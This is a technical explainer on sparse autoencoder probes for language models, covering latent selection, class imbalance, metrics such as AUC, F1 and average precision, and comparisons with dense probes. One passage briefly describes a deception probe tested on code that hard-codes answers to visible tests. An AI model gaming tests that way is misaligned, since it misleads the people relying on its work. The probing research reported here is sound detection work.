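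Kantamneni and colleagues were more interested in performance. They used 16 latents for probes that a person could still interpret and that might overfit less, and 128 for the best results. On almost all of the 113 tasks, AUC rose as they increased the number of latents, $k$, from 1 to 512. The rise was usually smooth, but on some tasks AUC jumped at a particular $k$, perhaps because the selection rule had only then included an important latent.

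Chanin's accuracy figures for two public Gemma Scope SAEs, both trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, show how much the choice of $k$ can change a score:

| Test | Width | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original test | 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| SAEBench's original test | 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes | 16,000 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| sae-probes | 65,000 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |

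On SAEBench's original test, going from one latent to five adds 13 points for the wider SAE, far more than the difference between the two SAEs at any $k$.

More latents don't always help when the test texts differ from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the living-room probe on prompts translated into French. A probe on one latent, picked by a language model as the most relevant of the eight, beat the probe on all eight by 0.024 in AUC. The same pruning raised AUC by 0.052 on a question-answering task but did not help on a third task, identifying politicians.

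Kantamneni and colleagues ran probes on all the available Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. A likely reason is that an SAE with more active latents discards less of the original activation, which matters especially for a probe that sees only the last token. Averaged over everything else, narrower SAEs did best, but width made almost no difference. They then used the highest available L0 at widths of 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million. They acknowledge that comparing these settings by test AUC leaks a little test information into the choice, but the effect is probably small because the trends hold over so many tasks.

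Karvonen and colleagues found a less regular pattern in their own SAEs. Moderate L0 values sometimes did best on sparse probing, though the highest one-latent scores came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The evidence that higher L0 helps is therefore stronger for probes with many latents than for probes with one.

### Rare positives make the selection noisier

The mean difference is an estimate from a sample. If a latent's values have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both classes, the variance of the estimated difference is

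$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

With 1,000 balanced examples, the bracketed term is $1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004$. With 5% positives, it is $1/50 + 1/950 = 0.021$, about 5.3 times as large, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large. With 1% positives, the variance is 25 times that of a balanced set. With 20% positives, the lowest share SAEBench accepts, the variance is only 1.6 times that of a balanced set, and with SAEBench's 4,000 training examples the effect is minor.

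The extra noise matters because the selection compares so many latents. Suppose 16,000 latents are unrelated to the concept and each has a standard deviation of 2. By chance, about one of them will have a mean difference of more than four standard errors, which is 0.51 in the balanced set and 1.16 in the set with 5% positives. A latent with a true mean difference of 1 would probably rank first in the balanced set, but an irrelevant latent could easily outrank it in the unbalanced set. In practice, standard deviations vary widely between latents, and the latents with large ones produce most of these chance differences.

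The variance grows by more than the factor of 5.3 for a latent that never fires on negatives. All of its variance comes from the positives, so cutting those from 500 to 50 makes the variance ten times as large. If such a latent fires on only 5% of positives, it has an 8% chance of not firing on any of the 50, and its measured difference is then zero.

Discarding negatives to balance the classes doesn't solve this. With 50 positives, cutting the negatives from 950 to 50 nearly doubles the bracket, to 0.04. The problem is the shortage of positives. Adding negatives always shrinks the bracket, but by less and less as it approaches $1/50$.

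The class ratio affects how noisy the mean difference is, but not the value it estimates. It can, however, change how mutual information ranks the latents. Suppose one latent fires on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, and another fires on 40% of positives and no negatives. In a balanced set, the first carries more information about the label (0.53 bits against 0.24). At 1% positives, the second carries more (0.028 bits against 0.025), because most of the first latent's firings are now on negatives. If both fire with the same strength, mean difference ranks the first latent higher at any ratio.

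### Rare positives move the intercept

For the fitted probe, the main effect of imbalance is much simpler. Bayes' rule splits the log odds of the label into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z)}{P(y=0\mid z)} = \log\frac{p(z\mid y=1)}{p(z\mid y=0)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $z$ holds the values of the chosen latents and $\pi$ is the share of positives. Only the term with $p(z \mid y)$ depends on the latents, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. If that term is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, as logistic regression assumes, the ideal weights are the same at every class ratio and only the intercept changes. The log odds of a positive are 0 when $\pi$ is 50%, −2.9 at 5% and −4.6 at 1%.

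A researcher can therefore train on balanced data and correct the intercept afterwards:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{train}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

The toy probe gave one held-out text a probability of 0.92. If basketball texts made up 1% of the collection instead of half, the correction would lower that to about 0.10. It would lower every text's log odds by the same amount, so the order of the texts and the AUC would not change, but scores that depend on a cut-off could change a lot.

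The correction assumes that only the proportions of positives and negatives change. If the negatives also become more varied, the weights may be wrong, and changing the intercept will not fix them.

### Class weighting and resampling

A common response to imbalance is to give the rare class more weight in the loss, by multiplying each positive's term by one constant and each negative's by another. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, the usual "balanced" weights are 10 and 0.53, a ratio of 19, which gives each class the same total weight. In the ideal case, this adds $\log 19 = 2.9$ to the intercept and exactly cancels the effect of the 5% ratio. The probe then flags more examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, and note that moving the cut-off is another way to make the same trade. A weighted probe's probabilities assume balanced classes, so they need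 the intercept correction before they can be read as real frequencies.

Copying each positive 19 times has the same effect as weighting it 19 times as heavily. Discarding negatives moves the intercept too.

For a one-latent probe, class weighting can change only the cut-off. The predicted probability rises or falls steadily with the latent's value, so the latent and the sign of its weight fix the order of the examples. The AUC is therefore the same with or without class weights, unless the fit is so poor that the sign flips or the latent's weight drops to zero.

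With several latents, the ranking can change because it depends on the ratios between their weights. These ratios barely move if the logistic form fits the data well and there are plenty of examples. They can shift when the form is wrong, because the weighted fit then emphasizes different examples, or when there are so few positives that one unusual text accounts for a large share of the loss.

The penalty can change the ranking too. In a set with 50 positives and 950 negatives, balanced weights increase the gradient of the summed loss for a latent with zero weight from 47.5 to 250 times the latent's mean difference. The same $\lambda$ is then in effect 5.3 times weaker, and latents it had excluded may enter the probe. A researcher who compares weighted and unweighted probes should therefore tune $\lambda$ separately for each, or the comparison will mix the effect of class weighting with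 that of a weaker penalty.

Class weights and copied positives don't change which latents the mean-difference rule selects, because the rule averages each class separately. Discarding negatives does affect the selection, because it makes the estimate of the negative mean noisier. When negatives are plentiful, it is better to use all of them to choose the latents, even if the probe is then fitted to a balanced subset.

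## How accuracy, F1, precision and AUC behave as the class ratio changes

A probe with a cut-off flags some texts as having the concept and leaves the rest. Three quantities determine its scores: the share of positives it flags, the share of negatives it flags, and the class ratio. Some scores don't depend on the class ratio, so if the two shares stay the same, a probe scores the same on a balanced task as on one with 1% positives. Others depend on it so heavily that changing the ratio can reverse the ranking of two probes.

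### The formulas

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of positives that the probe flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. As before, $\pi$ is the share of positives among all texts. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the probe gets right, and balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives:

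$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR}), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + 1 - \mathrm{FPR}}{2}$$

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi(1+\mathrm{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

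TPR and FPR are proportions within a single class, so adding more negatives of the same kind doesn't change them. Balanced accuracy depends only on these two rates, so it is the same at every ratio. The formulas for accuracy, precision and F1 also include $\pi$. If the negatives become more varied as positives become rarer, FPR changes, and so does balanced accuracy.

AUC and average precision need no cut-off, because they use only the order in which the probe ranks the texts. Let $s^+$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen negative. Then

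$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

AUC compares pairs of texts, one from each class, so it does not depend on $\pi$. It is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. Kantamneni and colleagues chose AUC for the 113 tasks because it does not depend on a particular cut-off.

To compute average precision, we take each positive text, measure the precision when we flag every text that scores at least as high, and average these precisions over all the positives. The result approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 at any class ratio but an average precision of about $\pi$, the fraction of texts that are positive, so an average precision of 0.3 is poor on a balanced task and very good on a task with 1% positives.

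### Two latents at three ratios

Suppose latent A fires on 30% of the positives and none of the negatives, as can happen when other latents cover the remaining instances of a concept. Latent B fires on 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. For simplicity, we treat each latent as either on or off, and count a text as flagged when the latent fires.

| Score | A at 50% positives | A at 5% | A at 1% | B at 50% positives | B at 5% | B at 1% |
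|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 94.75% | 94.95% |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Average precision | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Suppose feature A fires on 30% of positive texts and no negatives, while feature B fires on 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. On a balanced task, B scores higher than A on every metric except precision. At 1% positives, B still has the higher AUC and balanced accuracy, but A has the higher accuracy, F1 and average precision. In 10,000 texts with 100 positives, A would flag 30 positives and no negatives. B would flag 90 positives and 495 negatives, so fewer than one in six of the texts it flags would be positive.

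A's F1 doesn't change because its FPR is zero, so $\pi$ cancels from the formula, leaving $2\,\mathrm{TPR}/(1+\mathrm{TPR})$. B's F1 falls because its false positives increase relative to its true positives. As positives become rarer, the two latents cross first in accuracy, at about 7.7% positives, then in average precision, at about 2.9%, and then in F1, at about 2.4%.

### When always answering "no" wins

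When 5% of texts are positive, a probe that labels every text negative is 95% accurate. Probe B finds 90% of the positives but is only 94.75% accurate. Per 100 texts, it produces 4.5 true positives and 4.75 false positives, so slightly more than half of the texts it flags are negative.

A detector is more accurate than "always no" when $\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} > (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, which is the same as having a precision above one half. B is more accurate only when more than 5.3% of texts are positive. Below that, it is less accurate than "always no", even though its AUC is 0.925. A has no false positives, so it is more accurate than "always no" at every ratio, though by only 0.3 percentage points at 1% positives.

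As the majority class grows, accuracy moves towards the classifier's accuracy on that class. It stays constant only if the classifier does equally well on both classes, as in an example from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). The classifier in that example gets 60% of each class right, so its accuracy is 0.6 both with 10 positives and 10 negatives and with 5 positives and 15 negatives. Its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

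Chanin reports accuracy for both probing tests in his audit, which is reasonable on balanced tasks, where accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. He uses F1 for a separate measurement on artificial activations whose true features he knows. He matches each latent to its best-correlated feature and computes the F1 of the latent's firing against the feature's firing. The examples keep each feature's own frequency, so a latent matched to a rare feature loses precision if it fires too often.

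### Silent latents and tied scores

SAEs are sparse, so most latents are inactive on any given token. When a latent is inactive on two texts, both get the value zero, and a one-latent probe cannot rank one above the other. AUC counts such a pair as half a success. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives AUC as the number of correctly ordered pairs plus half the number of tied pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

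For A, 30% of positive-negative pairs are in the right order and 70% are tied, so its AUC is $0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65$. For B, 85.5% are in the right order, 14% are tied and 0.5% are in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.925. For any on/off latent, AUC equals $(1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})/2$, which is its balanced accuracy.

Real latents also vary in how strongly they fire, which lets a probe rank the texts on which they do. This helps B a little: its AUC could be as high as 0.95 if every firing on a positive were stronger than every firing on a negative, or as low as 0.90 in the opposite case. It doesn't help A, because all of A's ties are among texts where it is silent. In general, a latent that is silent on the texts it doesn't flag can never have an AUC above

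$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TPR}}{2}$$

To reach an AUC of 0.9, a latent has to fire on at least 80% of the positives, even if it never fires on a negative. A dense probe has no such limit, because its weighted sum of thousands of numbers almost never gives two texts the same score. Pooling over tokens reduces ties, since a latent that is silent on the last token may have fired earlier in the text. Using more latents also reduces ties, because two texts tie only if the probe gives them the same total score.

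*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, AUC and F1 for several SAE designs on the 113 tasks, and the results probably show this effect. In one baseline, a latent counts as active only if its estimated probability of being present is above one half. With one latent per probe, the baseline's average accuracy and AUC were identical to three decimals at all four widths tested. At 16,000 latents, for example, both were 0.761. The formula gives equal accuracy and AUC on balanced tasks when latents are effectively on or off. With five latents per probe, the AUC rose to 0.842 and the accuracy to 0.801.

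The same study shows that the choice of score can matter even when classes are balanced. At a width of 16,000 and with one latent, the study's own design, BeFOND, had slightly higher accuracy than the established BatchTopK design (0.771 against 0.767) but a lower AUC (0.781 against 0.798). The accuracy gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the AUC gap is several times larger.

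Software can also handle ties in different ways. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe ranking the tied positives first, ranking the tied negatives first, or averaging the two. For A, these give an AUC of 1.00, 0.30 and 0.65 respectively. They say that ROC tools normally use the average or rank the negatives first, and ranking the negatives first would make a perfectly precise latent look worse than guessing. Average precision has a similar problem. For A on a balanced task it is 0.65, but the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.73 when interpolated across the tied texts by the method Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend.

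### F1 depends on the cut-off and on the name of the positive class

The example assumes that a probe flags a text whenever its latent fires, but a fitted probe may not. If the latent is either on or off, an unpenalised logistic regression gives firing texts a probability equal to the latent's precision in the training data. At 5% positives, that probability is 0.49 for B, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the probe flags nothing and its F1 is zero. If the researcher weights the classes equally in the loss, the probability rises to 0.95, the probe flags every firing text, and F1 is 0.63.

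For this reason, an F1 value on an unbalanced task is hard to interpret without the cut-off that produced it. A researcher can choose the cut-off that gives the best F1 on validation data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a study of classifying unbalanced data, instead flags the top-ranked examples, as many as the expected number of positives. On a credit card dataset with 0.17% fraud, it flags the top 0.17%. If the number of flagged examples equals the actual number of positives, precision, recall and F1 are all equal.

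Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) criticise F1 on related grounds in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They call a measure proper if no set of wrong probabilities can be expected to beat the correct ones. F1 is not proper, as B shows. At 5% positives and a cut-off of one half, the correct probabilities give an F1 of zero and the distorted ones give 0.63. They also ask that a measure either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of different errors. Of the 32 measures they review, F1 is the only one that meets neither requirement.

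F1 also depends on which class is called positive. Suppose 5% of texts are about basketball and B is the basketball latent. With basketball as the positive class, F1 is 0.63. If "not about basketball" is the positive class instead, and a text is flagged when B is inactive, the predictions are the same, but positives now make up 95% of the texts. Recall is 0.95, precision is 0.99, and F1 is 0.97. Accuracy and balanced accuracy don't change, and neither does AUC if the ranking is also reversed. An F1 of 0.97 is no better than always answering "yes", which scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, or 0.974 here. On a balanced task that baseline is 0.67, well above A's 0.46.

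This affects tests like the imbalance setting of sae-probes, which runs from 5% to 95% positives. If B's two rates stayed fixed across that range, its F1 would rise from 0.63 to 0.95 without any improvement in the latent, so a chart of F1 would not be symmetric around 50% positives. The AUC would stay at 0.925.

### The dispute over AUC and precision-recall measures

Many researchers prefer precision-recall measures to AUC when positives are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for this in 2015. In one of their simulations, a classifier flags half of the positives and 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 examples of each class, it flags 500 positives and 160 negatives, so its precision is about three quarters. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it flags 1,600 negatives, and precision drops to about a quarter. The ROC curve is identical in the two cases, so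 a reader who forgets how many negatives there are may think the classifier works well in both.

They also found a reversal on real data when they tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. On one test set, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054. They concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative on unbalanced data.

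McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better whenever classes are unbalanced. (AUROC is another name for the AUC used here.) Their first result writes both areas as averages over the positives. For a positive with score $t$, let $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ be the share of negatives that score higher, and $q(t)$ the share of all texts that do. If there are no ties,

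$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

The only difference that depends on the model is the division by $q(t)$. Because $q(t)$ is small near the top of the ranking, false positives there reduce AUPRC much more than those further down.

For example, suppose six texts, ranked from highest to lowest score, have the labels negative, positive, negative, negative, positive, negative. The AUC is 0.5 and the average precision is 0.45. Swapping the top two texts corrects one misordered pair and raises AUC to 0.625 and average precision to 0.70. Swapping the fourth and fifth texts instead also raises AUC to 0.625, but raises average precision only to 0.50.

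McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) should depend on how people will use the classifier. They recommend AUC for comparing models when no particular use is planned, and when missing a positive is especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are especially harmful and only the top of the list matters, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. One of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations is consistent with this advice. Two classifiers had the same AUC of 0.8, but the one that ranked more positives at the very top had the higher AUPRC on both balanced and unbalanced data.

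They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation of two groups with 5% and 1% positives, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group. In one version it made the ranking worse within the 1% group, whereas selecting by AUC improved it in both groups. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives.

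The claim they reject is common. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it, 167 without a citation. The claim still appears in recent work. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, warns that AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same point.

McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone doesn't settle the choice between AUC and AUPRC, but the class ratio still affects which model AUPRC ranks higher. In the example, B has the higher average precision when 50% of texts are positive, and A does when 1% are, although neither latent has changed. The ratio affects average precision through $q(t)$, because when positives are rare, most of the texts above a given score may be negatives. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods for predicting missing connections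 in networks, found that AUC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently on several networks when there were ten negatives for every positive.

Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC more firmly and write that "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading." In their view, AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes and was never meant to measure the costs of errors, so it is wrong to fault it for leaving them out. They recommend reporting AUC alongside a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, which makes those costs explicit. If a user would accept up to $r$ false alarms to find one more positive, then

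$$\text{net benefit} = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} - \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{r}$$

At 1% positives, B finds 60 more positives than A in 10,000 texts and raises 495 more false alarms, or 8.25 for each extra positive. Someone screening for a dangerous behaviour might accept nine false alarms per extra positive and should prefer B, while someone who has to read every flagged text might accept four and should prefer A. F1 also implies a trade-off between false alarms and missed positives, but the user can't choose it.

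*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues against both AUC and AUPRC when users need to limit the share of detections that are false. AUC doesn't control that share at all, and AUPRC measures it at each level of recall, but the user needs the recall at a fixed limit. If at most 50% of detections can be false and 1% of examples are positive, classifier A meets the limit and finds 30% of the positives, while classifier B doesn't meet it. On a balanced task, B meets the limit and finds 90%.

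Precision also matters to researchers who interpret models. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how well different scores judge whether a description fits a single unit of a network, a term they use to include SAE latents. For units whose concept they knew, they randomly doubled the number of inputs labelled with that concept. This made the label too broad, so a useful score should fall. F1 and AUPRC fell for more than 99% of units, but AUC fell for only 59% and balanced accuracy for 54%. Most cases where a score failed to fall involved rare concepts. In their theoretical version of the test, every score except recall passed for concepts present in more than 10% of inputs.

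Suppose a concept is present in 1% of texts, and an on/off latent fires on all of those texts and on an equal number of others. Its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its AUC is 0.995 because it fires on only about 1% of the texts without the concept (FPR = 0.0101). A researcher who looks only at the AUC would probably give the latent a label that is too narrow.

Sampling can hide the same problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs at random, the correlation between a unit's activity and the concept detected the extra labels in 99.9% of cases, but this fell to 60% when half the sample came from the inputs that activated the unit most strongly. Balancing a probing task is a milder version of the second kind of sampling, since it also makes rare inputs common.

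### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score | Changes with the class ratio? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do the scores separate the classes, whatever their proportions? | AUC | No | How ties are counted; with few positives, the estimate is noisy |
| How accurate is the probe on each class, on average? | Balanced accuracy | No | The cut-off |
| What share of all texts does the probe get right? | Accuracy | Yes | Whether it beats always giving the majority answer |
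| How many of the positives does the probe find? | Recall (TPR) | No | The FPR, since flagging everything gives a recall of 1 |
| When the latent fires, how likely is the concept? | Precision | Yes | Whether the negatives are typical and as common as in real use |
| How good is the balance of precision and recall at one cut-off? | F1 | Yes | The cut-off, the ratio and which class is positive |
| Are the top-ranked texts mostly positives? | Average precision | Yes | The baseline, which equals the share of positives |
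| Are the extra finds worth the extra false alarms? | Net benefit | Yes | How many false alarms a user would accept per find |

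## How SAE probes compare with probes on raw activations

An SAE probe with an AUC of 0.85 may be good or poor, depending on how a dense probe on the raw activations does on the same texts. The SAE has made the concept easier to detect if the dense probe reaches 0.70, but has lost something useful if it reaches 0.95. When labelled data are plentiful and balanced, dense probes usually win. SAE probes have beaten them mostly on long texts, where the evidence could be in any token, or on test data quite unlike the training data. Some of those wins disappeared against a stronger dense probe.

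### Why dense probes start ahead

Latents usually hold less information than the activation they come from, and for some concepts the loss is large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this loss for a published deception probe on Qwen3-8B, using test examples that contrasted correct code with code that hard-codes the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's margin survived when an SAE rebuilt the activations, and the other 74% lay in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

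An SAE probe can still outperform a probe on raw activations if the latents make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Latents may already correspond to useful concepts, and the encoder's nonlinearity can also help. Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has four latents with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, only one of which fires at a time. The label is 1 when the first or third latent fires, so the positives might be at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ and the negatives at $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. No straight line separates the two classes, and if the four points are equally common, every linear probe on the raw activations has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that adds the first and third latents separates the classes perfectly.

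Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that language models face a version of this problem because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. They estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which is between the two. But those figures are for recovering all the concepts, and a probe needs only one, which may be why dense probes still do well in practice.

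### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good tools. They call their design the quiver of arrows, with each probing method as an arrow. The quiver starts with five methods that use raw activations:

- **Logistic regression**, with a penalty on the squared weights.
- **PCA regression**, which first compresses the activations to at most 100 directions along which they vary most, then fits a logistic regression.
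- **K-nearest neighbours**, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts.
- **XGBoost**, which adds up many small decision trees, each one fitted to the errors of those before it.
- **A multilayer perceptron**, a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

The last three can draw curved boundaries, so nonlinearity alone doesn't give the SAE probes an edge. For each task, the researchers try ten settings of every method, pick the method with the best validation AUC, and record its AUC on the test set. They then add SAE probes to the quiver and pick again. The SAE probes are the logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents described earlier. If $P$ is the set of baseline methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

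$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P\cup S} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, and an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.89. The SAE probe is chosen from the enlarged quiver because its validation AUC is higher, and $\Delta$ is −0.01. If its validation AUC had been 0.90, logistic regression would have been chosen and $\Delta$ would have been zero, whatever the SAE probe's test AUC.

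The design guards against counting lucky wins. A researcher who trains dozens of SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will find some wins by chance, but nobody deploying a probe can choose it by its test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had made this mistake themselves. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the researchers had to choose the method by validation AUC, which didn't reliably identify the better one.

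Choosing a probe by validation AUC is noisy. With 1,024 training examples, the validation set has about 205. An AUC of 0.90 measured on that many balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.02, although the difference between two methods is usually less noisy because they share the same examples. Having more methods to choose from also makes it more likely that one scores highest by luck, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the baseline on test data, instead of choosing from a combined set of methods, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

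### Results with plentiful, balanced data

On Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the enlarged quiver picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, where the SAE probe had scored higher on validation data. Average test AUC fell slightly. The fall comes entirely from those 14 tasks, since $\Delta$ was exactly zero on the other 99. Among the baselines, plain logistic regression, which is simple and takes little compute, most often had the best test AUC.

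Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using a public SAE with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes showed clear gains on a few tasks that had not appeared on Gemma, but on average they were again no better than the baselines, even when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced.

To see whether newer SAE designs had closed the gap, the same researchers compared eight, from the ReLU SAEs of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 16 latents per probe, the later designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced MF-SAE, which beat the older SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tried, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 tasks.

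Delisle and Tan (2026) also found that dense probes did better on ordinary classification. They tested both kinds of probe on four datasets, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, with up to 2,000 training examples per class. Both kinds used averages over the same first 64 tokens. On the Gemma-2 models, dense probes were about 86% accurate and probes on 20 latents about 80%. Part of that gap comes from limiting the SAE probes to 20 inputs.

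Faulty labels, which affect several of the 113 tasks, can't explain the whole gap either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic probes to detect the 4,096 most common features in their artificial model, where every true feature is known. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. However, the probes had a large advantage because they were trained on two million labelled activations.

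Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace the problem to the SAE's dictionary. They compared SAEs with an older method that searches for the best sparse code for each input instead of using a fixed encoder. This method, with a dictionary learned for it, was the only unsupervised one to beat raw-activation probes on Pythia-70M, and it beat TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets. But when they ran the same search on an SAE's dictionary in controlled experiments, the gap remained, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong. If that holds for large models, better encoders won't be enough to make SAE probes competitive.

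### Probes that use every token

The main evidence for SAE probes came from experiments that let them use all the tokens in a text. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They took each latent's maximum activation over the prompt, trained on synthetic prompts, and tested on several other sets. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had one million latents, and included extra biology text in the training data for both SAEs.

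On the synthetic test sets, the SAE probes did as well as raw-activation probes or slightly better. On a test set labelled "human", raw activations from the last token did better. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so it may overfit to quirks of the synthetic data. They also asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

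Kantamneni and colleagues thought that a weak baseline, raw activations max-pooled dimension by dimension, had produced part of the SAE advantage. They instead let a dense probe learn which tokens matter. An attention-pooled probe has two weight vectors, $q$ and $v$. The first sets how much each token counts, and the second measures the concept at that token:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

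Suppose the five tokens of "The Celtics won again." have $q\cdot x_t$ values of −1, 4, 0, 0 and −1, and $v\cdot x_t$ values of 0, 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. "Celtics" gets 95% of the weight, and the score is 2.87. A plain average of the $v\cdot x_t$ values would be 0.74.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes, each using 128 latents, with probes on raw activations on a random sample of their tasks. Without pooling, SAE probes beat the last-token dense probe on 2.2% of the tasks. With max-pooling, they beat it on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added attention-pooled probes to the baselines and used validation AUC to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the SAE probes and the baselines.

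These percentages are based on few tasks. The paper reports a sample of 60 tasks, but its full results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% would then be a difference of five tasks. The individual scores are more informative, and the table shows test AUCs for five of the tasks, using an SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
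|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

On hate speech, the SAE probe does much worse than the last-token dense probe without pooling and much better with it, as one would expect if a single offensive word early in a text can determine the label. The attention-pooled probe does better still. On happy tweets and entertainment news, the pooled SAE probe keeps a small lead. On physical common sense, where the model has to process a whole question and answer, pooling makes the SAE probe much worse.

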